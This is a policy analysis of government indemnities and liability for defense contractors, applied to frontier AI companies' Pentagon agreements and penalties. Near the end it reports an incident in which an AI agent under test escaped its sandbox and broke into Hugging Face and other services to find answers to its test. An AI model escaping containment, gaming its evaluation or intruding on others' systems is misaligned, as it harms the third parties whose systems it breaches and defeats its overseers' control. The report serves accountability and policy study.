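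Employers ordinarily pay for many of the wrongs their employees commit at work, which encourages employers to hire and supervise well. The Air Force worries about losses too large for the employer to survive. How often such losses would ruin an employer depends partly on insurance. LaPlante told Congress in 2022 that the Navy believed contractors could get adequate insurance for the Tomahawk, though a policy might not cover deliberate wrongdoing.

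A wider exclusion also gives a company more reason to look for problems before an accident. When an indemnity excludes only senior managers' misconduct, the company is safer if those managers never hear about falsified tests. Their ignorance no longer protects it once the exclusion covers anyone's misconduct. After an accident, however, the wider exclusion gives the company a strong reason to hide evidence that an employee acted deliberately.

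Victims could lose the most from the Navy's exclusions, because the government no longer promises to cover their claims when one applies. People hurt by deliberate wrongdoing would then have less secure compensation than people hurt by an honest mistake.

### How much loss the contractor keeps

The Navy could not use its new clause with the fourth contractor, which worked on the Virginia-class program. According to GAO, the two sides instead agreed on an indemnity that works like an insurance policy with a deductible. It applies when an operating official's willful misconduct, fraud or bad faith causes a loss that the contractor's aviation insurance does not fully cover. The contractor pays the first $1 million, the Navy pays the rest up to $1 billion, and the contractor pays everything above that. The Navy does not indemnify claims arising from similar misconduct by a principal official.

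If insurance pays nothing, the parties divide a loss as follows:

| Size of the loss | Contractor pays | Navy pays | Cost to the contractor of one more dollar of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing | $1 |
| $100 million | $1 million | $99 million | Nothing |
| $3 billion | $2.001 billion | $999 million | $1 |

If an accident causes between $1 million and $1 billion in harm, the contractor pays the same amount however bad the accident is. Suppose a yearly audit of its operating officials costs $100,000 and cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 1% to 0.5%. The audit prevents $500,000 of expected harm a year but saves the contractor only $5,000, so the contractor has no financial reason to pay for it.

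The incentive is much stronger for very large accidents. If the same audit instead cut the chance of a $3 billion accident from 0.1% to 0.05%, it would save the contractor about $1 million a year. This arrangement therefore deters catastrophes more than an ordinary deductible does, because with a deductible the government pays for all damage above a fixed amount.

However, the top layer works only if the contractor can pay. A $3 billion accident would bankrupt a contractor with $1.2 billion and leave about $800 million of claims unpaid. The contractor would also have no financial reason to keep the accident from getting worse. The Navy's arrangement exposes the contractor to the kind of loss that usually justifies an indemnity, but only when an operating official has behaved very badly.

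A percentage share would avoid the gap in the middle. If the contractor paid 25% of every loss, the audit would save it $125,000 a year in the $100 million case and $375,000 in the $3 billion case, so it would pay for the audit in both. Its bill for the $3 billion accident would be $750 million instead of $2.001 billion. The government would pay more after the largest accidents, and the contractor would have less reason to prevent very small ones. But victims would depend less on the contractor's solvency.

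A 25% share still would not be enough to persuade the contractor to take the $60 million precaution in the earlier example, which required a share above 60%. A share small enough for the contractor to survive will encourage it to take cheap precautions, but often not expensive ones.

### What insurance comes first

An agency can require the contractor to buy insurance, so that the government pays only for losses the policy doesn't cover. The contractor then has to satisfy the insurers. But insurers of defense contractors split each policy among themselves, so each has less reason to inspect than their total exposure suggests. In one policy that GAO examined, the insurers' shares ranged from 2% to 17.5%.

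Suppose an inspection program costing $3 million a year would reduce expected claims by $10 million. The insurers would benefit from funding it together, but the insurer with a 17.5% share would save only $1.75 million and would not fund it alone. That insurer typically leads the group and sets the policy's terms, so it could require the contractor to pay for inspections. An agency could also require them before accepting the policy.

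One major contractor told GAO that it used a captive insurer, an insurance company that a business sets up to cover its own risks. A captive can leave the contractor's own money at stake, unless it passes the risk on to other insurers. But it does not provide the outside scrutiny that an independent insurer might.

Requiring insurance also makes some money available to victims even if the contractor fails. But if the agency requires more coverage than insurers will sell, the contractor may have to refuse the work. The agency can avoid this by requiring only the coverage the contractor can buy at a reasonable price, though the government will then take on more of the risk.

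### What the contractor pays for the promise

An agency could charge the contractor a fee for the indemnity and list the precautions that would lower the fee. These discounts encourage care only if the contractor keeps what it saves, so the agency should not reimburse the fee.

The U.S. government took such savings away in its 1976 swine flu vaccination program. Under that year's *Public Law 94-380*, a manufacturer whose insurer refunded part of its premium for a good claims record had to pass the refund on to the government. Manufacturers also could not profit from vaccine against the swine flu strain. They therefore had no financial reason to earn a refund.

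A fee is likely to raise the contract price, and a contractor that thinks the fee is too high may turn down the work. Discounts reward only listed precautions, so an agency would have to update the list as it learned more about the risk.

### Fines and punitive damages

American rules already prevent the government from reimbursing most fines as a cost of the contract, but the standard indemnity does not mention fines. A better clause would expressly exclude them and require the government's consent to any settlement that exchanges a smaller fine for larger damages. It could also exclude punitive damages while still covering ordinary compensation.

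Excluding fines from the indemnity does not directly reduce what victims receive, because fines go to the state. Excluding punitive damages could leave victims with less if the contractor cannot pay, but the government would still cover their actual losses. The contractor would face some additional risk, including fines for honest mistakes, and might charge more for the work.

This exclusion helps only if the fines are large enough to deter violations. The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025) describes the penalties for launch companies, which also benefit from a government promise to pay outsiders' claims. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, can fine a company up to $100,000 per violation per day. In 2024 it proposed $633,009 in penalties against SpaceX for allegedly breaking license requirements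 during two launches. The proposed penalties equal about 0.1% of the $500 million of insurance that the largest launches can require.

The FAA can also suspend or revoke a license, which could cost a busy launch company far more. But SpaceX conducts about five of every six American launches, so a long suspension would hurt its customers too, including the government. If a suspension follows a serious injury, the law requires the FAA to keep it as brief as possible.

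### Paying victims and then billing the contractor

Leaving part of a loss with the contractor can leave victims unpaid. Recourse avoids this problem because the government pays the victims in full, then recovers some or all of the money from a contractor that was at fault. If the contractor goes bankrupt, the loss falls on the government rather than the victims.

Suppose the firm with $50 billion at stake negligently skips the $60 million precaution, and the $100 billion accident happens. Without an indemnity, the victims could recover at most $50 billion. With full recourse, the government would pay them $100 billion and could then recover up to $50 billion from the firm. The firm would face the same bill for negligence as without an indemnity, so it would again have enough reason to buy the precaution.

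Recourse for negligence also gives careful contractors the protection they need most, because a contractor that took proper care would owe nothing, even after a catastrophe. The remaining risk is that a court might wrongly find it negligent, which could still worry a cautious board when the technology is new and nobody agrees on what proper care is.

An agency could reduce that fear by capping the amount it can recover. In the example, a cap of $10 billion would make negligence cost the firm $20 million a year. That would justify many precautions but not the one costing $60 million, which would need a cap above $30 billion. Victims would receive the same compensation under any cap, so the choice would affect only the contractor and the taxpayer.

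Under the standard Public Law 85-804 clause, the government apparently gives up this kind of recourse, so an agency would have to explicitly reserve the right to recover.

The indemnity would also have to specify how serious a contractor's fault must be before the contractor pays. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 protects certain contractors that develop countermeasures against terrorism. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation Shielding Businesses and Individuals from Tort Liability* (2020), people injured by the work must claim against the government, which can recover from the contractor only for gross misconduct or breach of contract. A contractor whose carelessness falls short of gross misconduct may therefore pay nothing, unless that carelessness also breached its contract.

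### Safety and reporting duties

This makes the contract's safety terms important. If they require a particular test before each delivery and the contractor skips it, the government can seek recovery without proving what a reasonable company would have done. Specific duties are easier to enforce than a general duty to be careful, but they can become outdated, and they do little about dangers that only the contractor knows about.

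A contract can help by requiring the contractor to report near misses, failed tests and newly discovered dangers within a few days. The contractor might still keep quiet if it could lose the indemnity by reporting, so it would be better to penalize hiding a danger more heavily than the danger itself. For example, the contractor might owe 5% of the damage from a danger that it had reported and was fixing, but 25% if it had hidden the danger.

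Under many insurance policies, the insurer would not pay after a serious breach. A government that did the same would strongly deter breaches, at least by solvent contractors, but it could leave victims with nothing because of contract terms they had never seen. It might also back down and pay anyway, as some state fuel-tank funds did when owners broke the rules. A threat to increase the contractor's share of the cost while still paying victims is more credible.

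The U.S. swine flu act was harsher about a manufacturer's duty to help the government defend against claims about its vaccine. If the manufacturer refused, a court could remove its protection and make it the defendant in the government's place. This gave manufacturers a strong reason to share their records, but it would have forced an injured person to collect from the manufacturer instead of the government.

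### Three laws compared

Congress has combined these terms in very different ways. The U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* requires a launch company to insure against the "maximum probable loss" to outsiders, or show that it can pay that amount itself. The FAA calculates this as the greatest loss it can reasonably expect from the launch. The required amount is capped at $500 million or the most insurance available at a reasonable cost, whichever is less. The government may pay claims above the required amount.

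The government can then pay up to $1.5 billion more in 1989 dollars, roughly $4 billion today. The U.S. Code's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements* excludes claims that result from the company's willful misconduct. The launch company can be liable again for anything above the government's share. As with the Virginia-class arrangement, more harm costs the company nothing across a wide range of losses.

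One advantage of this scheme is that the insurance requirement varies with the launch. A company that chooses a flight path farther from people and buildings can presumably lower its maximum probable loss and buy less insurance. The company also needs a license, so a regulator reviews its safety before each new kind of operation.

Under the SAFETY Act, the Department of Homeland Security decides how much insurance a seller of anti-terrorism technology must carry, and the seller's liability after a terrorist attack is generally capped at that amount. According to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the department can also certify that a product works as intended and is safe to use. The Congressional Research Service explains that the Act can create a presumption that the government contractor defense applies, in which case a victim could recover nothing from the seller.

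Once the seller is protected, it has little financial reason to prevent harm above the cap, so the main safeguard is the department's review before any attack. Unlike the launch scheme, the Act provides no second layer of government money for victims.

The swine flu act made the government pay claims first, then let it seek repayment from companies that had been negligent or breached their contracts. Suppose each law is applied to a negligent company that causes $1 billion of harm to outsiders. Suppose also that launch companies and technology sellers must carry $200 million of insurance, and that the contractor defense does not apply.

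| Law | Victims can receive | Company and its insurers pay | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial space launch | $1 billion, if Congress provides the money | $200 million | $800 million |
| SAFETY Act | $200 million from the seller | $200 million | Nothing |
| Swine flu act | $1 billion | Up to $1 billion, if the government proves negligence | Whatever it does not recover |

As written, the swine flu act is the best of the three for both victims and deterrence, but its recourse was much weaker in practice.

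The government needed the act because vaccine makers could not get full liability cover and, in July 1976, threatened to stop production. According to a 1977 GAO audit, one insurance official estimated that defending against claims could cost $9.5 billion to $25 billion even if none had merit. The manufacturers worried that courts might hold them liable for injuries when they had made the vaccine properly but nobody had warned patients adequately. They did not ask for protection against their own negligence.

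About 45 million people received the vaccine before the program stopped in December 1976, after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal nerve disease. GAO reported in 1981 that the government had paid about $13.2 million in compensation by October 1980. Claims that the government had settled by the end of 1979 took an average of 611 days to process.

Some victims did not have to prove that anyone was at fault. If the government agreed that a person had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after vaccination, that person had to prove only that the vaccine caused it, according to a court judgment on Casemine, a legal database. This made compensation easier to get, but it left open whether a manufacturer had been negligent. The government would have had to prove negligence separately to get its money back.

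This would have been hard to prove. Federal officials had tested every lot of vaccine before its release, which GAO thought might significantly reduce the chance of recovering anything from the manufacturers. The government had also taken responsibility for warning patients. Its original consent form did not specifically mention nerve disorders, although a federal advisory committee had listed them as a possible reaction. The harm may have had little to do with how carefully the manufacturers worked.

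Even if the government had won a claim against a negligent manufacturer, the manufacturer might have paid nothing. The four manufacturers had $230 million of cover against such claims. GAO explained that the first $10 million came from a self-insurance fund that the government paid for, and any money left in the fund would return to the government. More than 60 insurance companies provided the other $220 million for a premium of $8.65 million, which the government also paid.

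If the government had proved negligence and recovered $50 million, the first $10 million would have been its own money, and the insurers would have paid the other $40 million. The manufacturers would have started paying only after claims and legal costs had used up the full $230 million, about 17 times what the victims had received by October 1980. The premium would not have changed with the number of claims either. The Congressional Budget Office had expected the government to recover only $2.58 million from everyone in the program, and the self-insurance fund could have covered all of it.

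An agency that wanted recourse to deter carelessness could fix much of this in the contract. It could require the contractor to pay part of any recovery from its own profits, and bar the contractor from insuring that part or charging it to the government. Independent investigators could decide whether the contractor was negligent, even when victims do not have to prove negligence.

The agency would also need a reason to pursue a contractor it still wants to work with. The swine flu act has a useful provision, which required the government to report to Congress twice a year on its claims for recovery and to give detailed reasons whenever it chose not to seek recovery.

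## What protection do frontier AI contractors have now?

The Pentagon could have put any of these terms into its agreements with frontier AI companies, but the public cannot check whether it did. The government has released heavily redacted versions of some agreements and kept the others secret.

### The 2025 prototype agreements

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototypes of military AI tools for up to $200 million. The Intercept, an American news site, sued for the paperwork with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the companies agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models, join tabletop exercises and forecast the dangers of their own future products. Later versions of the agreements added deliverables,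 but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

If someone gets hurt, the forecasts could help either side in court. A written warning would help a company use the government contractor defense, which requires it to disclose the dangers it knows about, but it could also help a victim prove that the company foresaw the accident. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. Liability probably worsens the conflict, because it gives a company reason to mention many dangers vaguely and none in detail.

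The Intercept describes no term on liability, indemnity or insurance, but its story covers only part of the 400 pages, and the redactions could hide such a term. The agreements probably contain no indemnity, because indemnities are rare in defense work, though KBR's indemnity in Iraq stayed secret until injured soldiers sued.

The companies earn little from these agreements compared with the harm a serious AI accident could do. The contract database HigherGov lists a potential value of about $2 million for OpenAI's agreement, although the Pentagon announced it as worth $200 million. Even at the higher figure, a cautious company might want protection before taking on a risk that could cost it billions.

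### Can a prototype agreement include an indemnity?

Anthropic describes its 2025 award as a "prototype other transaction agreement." Other transactions are agreements that the Pentagon uses partly to attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracts. The Department of Defense's *OT Guide* (2023) explains that the Federal Acquisition Regulation does not govern how agencies award them and that the two sides negotiate most terms. A slide in *Other Transactions Comprehensive Training* (2026), from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, states that "Everything is negotiable." An other transaction therefore does not automatically include the standard indemnity clause.

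The Department of Defense guide says that choosing this kind of agreement does not expand the money available to an agency. An open-ended promise to pay a company's losses would still violate the Antideficiency Act unless Congress had authorized it. The company would therefore need an indemnity under one of the two indemnity statutes, both of which authorize indemnities in "contracts."

It is unclear whether a prototype agreement counts as a contract for this purpose. DFARS's *Indemnification under contracts involving both research and development and other work* (2026) also refers only to contracts. The statute for such research agreements describes them as transactions "other than contracts," which suggests that Congress saw them as something different. But a prototype agreement is an enforceable bargain, and Congress passed Public Law 85-804 in 1958 to free defense agencies from contracting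 formalities, so a Pentagon lawyer could reasonably argue that the law covers any such bargain. A company with billions at stake would probably not want to rely on that argument.

Two routes are safer. An agency could promise a fixed sum that it already has, such as $20 million set aside from its current budget. This would avoid an open-ended commitment but would cover little of the damage from a catastrophe. Or the company could wait until after the prototype stage. According to DARPA, a successful prototype can lead to an extension, a new agreement of the same kind or an ordinary procurement contract. An ordinary contract could clearly include an indemnity under Public Law 85-804 if the agency head approved one. An AI company may therefore have its best chance of an indemnity just as the military starts using its product widely.

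If a company did obtain a promise and the agency refused to honor it, the company could not automatically go to a board of contract appeals, as KBR did. The Contract Disputes Act, which provides for many such appeals, does not apply to prototype agreements. An earlier edition of the Pentagon's guidance, *OT Guide* (2002), says a company can take a dispute to the Court of Federal Claims instead.

The Judgment Fund, a standing pot of federal money for paying court judgments, can cover some liabilities under other transaction agreements (OTAs) without the agency having to repay it, according to *Exploring OTAs* (2024), a set of training slides from the Public Contracting Institute. An official who made a risky promise might then never see the cost in the program's own budget, and would have less reason to ask whether the company was being careful.

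Prototype agreements could also weaken the rule against reimbursing fines, which applies to ordinary contracts. For prototype agreements that pay a company's costs, the Department of Defense recommends covering what "a reasonable and prudent person would incur" and suggests that officials consider defining allowable costs in advance. If an agreement did not mention fines, the company could argue that they were allowable. OpenAI's 2025 agreement pays a fixed amount, according to the Pentagon's announcement, so under its original terms the company would have to pay any fine itself.

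### The classified agreements of 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon began extending this work to its classified networks. On February 27 OpenAI signed an agreement that lets the military use its model for "all lawful purposes," and it published part of the wording the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that the military would use the model only through the cloud, that OpenAI would keep full discretion over its safety systems, and that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. The published extracts cover how the military can use the model, but not who would compensate an outsider if the model failed.

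The version the government released to The Intercept has a fully redacted section called "System Oversight." The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

Another document defined a special set of OpenAI models as having "minimal refusal rates," meaning they would rarely turn down a request. OpenAI said the Pentagon had proposed this wording and the company had rejected it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that a government lawyer first confirmed the document as the signed version and later said it was not. The corresponding passage in the February 27 agreement is entirely redacted.

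Google's terms are reportedly looser than OpenAI's. Axios, citing The Information, reported in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that the company "can't veto usage."

Control over the safety settings could affect who is responsible for an accident. Suppose the Pentagon asks a company in writing to switch off a filter, and the model then damages a bystander's computers. The company can argue that the Pentagon chose the risk. Under an ordinary cost-reimbursement contract, it might also be able to charge a resulting fine to the government, because of the exception for written instructions. But the bystander could still sue the company, and because a duty to change settings is not an indemnity, the company would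 have to pay if it lost.

OpenAI's arrangement seems better for deterrence, if it works as the company describes, because the company that understands the model also controls its safeguards and has a reason to get them right. Under the terms reported for Google, engineers may have to make a change they know is dangerous. The agreement should at least require them to warn the official first, but the public cannot see whether it does.

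On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI. In a letter to the defense secretary that July, Senator Warren (2026), a Democrat, complained that Congress had received no meaningful details of the terms. The Miami Herald reported, citing people briefed on the talks, that at least some of the companies had obtained safeguards similar to those Anthropic wanted.

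Warren asked ten questions, mostly about surveillance, autonomous weapons and testing. She did not ask directly who would pay if a model harmed someone, though her request for the full contracts would have covered this. An indemnity could easily go unnoticed, since agencies do not have to tell Congress before granting one under Public Law 85-804.

### Terms for civilian agencies

Commercial software terms often make the customer indemnify the seller. A federal official who clicked "accept" could commit the government to an unlimited payment. The Federal Acquisition Regulation therefore includes a clause that makes these indemnities unenforceable against the government when they would violate the Antideficiency Act. An AI company that sells to an agency under an ordinary contract cannot get an indemnity through its standard terms of service.

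The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the government, proposed its own AI terms in March 2026. They would let agencies use an AI system for any lawful purpose and make the company that holds the contract responsible for the AI developer's compliance. Sellers would have a stronger reason to ask for an indemnity because they would take on more responsibility while having less say over how agencies use their products.

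### What penalties can an AI contractor face?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

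| Exposure | Largest amount | Does it reach military work? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Only where it does not strictly conflict with a federal contract |
| RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | Only as far as federal law allows |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | Not for systems used exclusively for defense or national security |
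| Lawsuits by victims | No general ceiling | Yes, unless a defense bars the claim |
| False Claims Act | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty per claim | Yes |
| Exclusion from contracts | The lost business | Yes |

The state fines are far too small to replace the threat of liability. In the earlier worked example, the fully indemnified contractor would buy the $60 million precaution only if it faced a fine above $240 million, and $1 million is less than half of 1% of that. The European fine could be large enough. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which would make the precaution worth buying if regulators caught the omission in more than 4% of years. But regulators could impose the fine only if European law required the precaution.

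SB 53 also gives contractors what amounts to a narrow immunity. It exempts them from requirements that conflict with their federal contracts. If a classified agreement forbade a company to disclose an incident, California could not fine the company for failing to report it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity.

The European exemption for military uses is also narrower than it first appears. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* notes that the most far-reaching civil AI laws exclude military uses but can still affect them, because the same technology serves both markets. If a company sells one model to both banks and the Army, the Army's use does not exempt the model from the rules that apply when banks use it. A separate model built only for the military would be easier to exempt.

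Damages could be much larger than any of these fines, but nobody knows how often victims would win. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm, or how careful a developer has to be. The developer trains the model, but it can argue that the customer told the model what to do. In military work, it can also raise the government contractor defense. This uncertainty probably weakens deterrence now, but a single large verdict could change that quickly.

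The False Claims Act punishes companies that knowingly deceive the government to get paid, and it covers prototype agreements as well as ordinary contracts. If a company billed the Pentagon $10 million for a model after faking a required safety test, and a court found the model worthless, the company would owe $30 million plus a penalty for each false claim. The law gives contractors a strong reason to report their tests honestly, but it does not punish a company that does very few tests and says so.

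### Losing the government's business

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk shows how severe exclusion can be. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026, after talks broke down, the Pentagon ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

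The two court rulings on Anthropic's supply chain risk designation differ because the Pentagon used two laws. In August, a California judge ruled for Anthropic, finding that one law concerns sabotage by an "adversary," which did not describe a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), she also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking out. The other law covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works. In September, the appeals court in Washington held, two to one, that training Claude to refuse certain tasks fits that description, whatever the company's motive.

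Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defense system using Claude might "fail to engage." The danger is real, since soldiers could die if a system failed in combat. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

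On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case over the supply chain label, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing by the full court, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

The designation also affects Anthropic's customers until a court or the Pentagon changes it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to check their defense work for direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology and to be careful about what they certify. A contractor that knowingly gave a false certification to get paid could face a claim under the False Claims Act.

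Losing an agreement worth up to $200 million is a much larger penalty than a $1 million state fine, and the Pentagon imposed it within days of the talks failing. But the Pentagon was punishing a disagreement over restrictions, not an accident. A contractor that wants to keep the Pentagon's business now has a reason to drop any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes, including one that protects outsiders.

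### Liability exemptions and leniency

On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that AI companies were asking for an exemption from liability and that the government should not give them one. He said the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate."

FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slowdown in AI development and for a narrow government waiver covering certain conversations about safety. He presumably meant an antitrust waiver, since competitors who agree to slow down could be accused of collusion. The article also reports that OpenAI had earlier supported an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI.

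Only the Illinois bill would have reduced what victims could recover, and neither proposal was an indemnity. Bessent's reasoning would still count against a full indemnity, because a developer is not really liable for what it builds if the government pays the damages.

The White House task force on AI, which President Trump announced on October 4, at first took a similar position. On October 9, after Anthropic revealed a breach, it warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. In an interview on October 17, its head, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that the vice chair, Scott Kupor, pointed to existing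 product-liability law.

In mid-November, the task force urged federal agencies to limit, for at least 12 months, the regulatory liability of AI companies that voluntarily disclose critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news post by the software company Emergent. Officials reportedly worried that the threat of enforcement was discouraging companies from sharing information.

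This is leniency, and it need not conflict with what Bessent said. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and does $30 million of damage. Suppose also that a federal regulator would normally impose a $2 million fine, and that the hospital wins its lawsuit if the law lets it sue.

| Protection | Developer pays | Hospital receives | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $32 million | $30 million | Nothing |
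| Leniency for reporting | $30 million | $30 million | Nothing |
| Immunity from lawsuits | $2 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Indemnity for damages | $2 million | $30 million | $30 million |

In this example, leniency removes only a small part of what the developer would pay, while immunity and indemnity each remove most of it. If victims rarely sued or usually lost, the fine would be the developer's main concern, and waiving it could remove most of the deterrent.

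Leniency also works better when companies that stay silent risk a larger penalty. The Department of Energy reduces fines for nuclear contractors that report their own violations, while those that don't report risk the full amount. AI companies face no comparable general federal penalty for failing to report. The White House accord that leading developers signed in September is voluntary, and PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* notes that it does not require them to publish their audit results. Clayton has said the task force is considering mandatory reporting, which would give companies a clearer reason to come forward.

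Federal leniency would not stop states from pursuing AI companies themselves. In the autumn of 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI while investigating incidents involving its models. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* quotes him as saying that developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks by their models "can and should be held legally accountable." A company that reports an incident to the federal government in exchange for leniency might therefore be giving evidence to California, unless federal officials keep the report confidential.

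### Bills in Congress

Some of the state penalties might not last. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would override certain state AI laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Under the draft, only a federal judge in Washington could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the model would have to pose an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, before a judge could suspend it.

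The threshold is high, and the draft comes from a company that the law would regulate. If Congress removed the state duties without adding federal fines, developers would no longer face one of the few financial penalties that apply before anyone gets hurt. But the loss would be small at current amounts, and a judge's order to stop a model could cost a developer much more than a $1 million fine.

Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte have introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks. According to The Vanguard USA, another Senate bill would cover incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, so it would apply most directly to military contractors. These proposals mainly concern when the government can stop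 a model and what companies must report. They would leave the Pentagon free to decide, contract by contract, whether to seek approval for an indemnity and on what terms.

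## What would an indemnity for frontier AI do to deterrence?

No frontier AI company is publicly known to have a government indemnity, so nobody can yet observe how one would affect the care a developer takes. But an accident in July 2026 led to many of the kinds of expenses that such an indemnity would have to address.

### The Hugging Face breach under the standard clause

OpenAI was testing models in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. One was unreleased and running without the usual safety filters. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, an agent escaped the sandbox through a flaw in software that handled code packages. It identified Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as a likely source of answers to its test and broke into the company's systems.

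Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and brought in outside specialists. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reported that OpenAI had used 3 million hours of chip time, worth an estimated $4 million to $15 million, to investigate, and had found four other services that its agents had breached.

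Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power so Hugging Face's users could build cyber defenses. He had not sued by late July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. It argues that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*).

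Suppose OpenAI had been running the test under an Army contract that included the standard indemnity clause and defined break-ins by an AI agent as an unusually hazardous risk.

| Cost | Would the standard clause cover it? |
|---|---|
| Rebuilding Hugging Face's machines | Probably, if OpenAI is liable, as damage to property or loss of its use |
| Replacing credentials as a precaution | Doubtful, because nothing may have been damaged |
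| Claims by people whose private data leaked, if any did | Probably not, unless they were injured or lost property |
| The $100 million of computing power | No, unless it settled a covered claim |
| OpenAI's own investigation | Probably not, except for work needed to defend a covered claim |
| OpenAI's lost profits | No |
| California's penalties and any forfeited profits | Probably not |

The clause dates from 1984, and its list of losses suits an explosion better than a hack. It would have left OpenAI with most of the costs of this breach, and so with most of its financial reason to prevent another. But if an agent shut down a hospital and patients died, the clause would cover the families' claims, removing most of the disaster's cost to the company. An AI contractor would presumably ask for a clause that also covered stolen data and financial losses.

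These results would be the same whether or not OpenAI had been careless. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "predictable" and said it was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has found. The Next Web reported that some security researchers blamed a badly configured sandbox. If they are right, the misconfiguration would be ordinary negligence, which the clause covers.

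The company would still have to pay California's penalties, but they might be small. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, much less than OpenAI's investigation cost. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for each customer who relied on a misleading promise about safety.

### A $5 billion accident

A larger accident shows how much the terms of an indemnity matter. Suppose an AI agent working under a defense contract disables computers at hundreds of hospitals, and its developer owes outsiders $5 billion for deaths, injuries and lost use of equipment. The developer has $500 million of insurance above a $50 million deductible.

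Without an indemnity, the developer pays its $50 million deductible and the $4.45 billion of losses above its insurance coverage, for a total of $4.5 billion. Under the standard clause, the government pays the $4.45 billion and the developer pays only the deductible. If the contract instead makes the developer bear 10% of the losses above its coverage, the developer pays $445 million plus the deductible, or $495 million in total.

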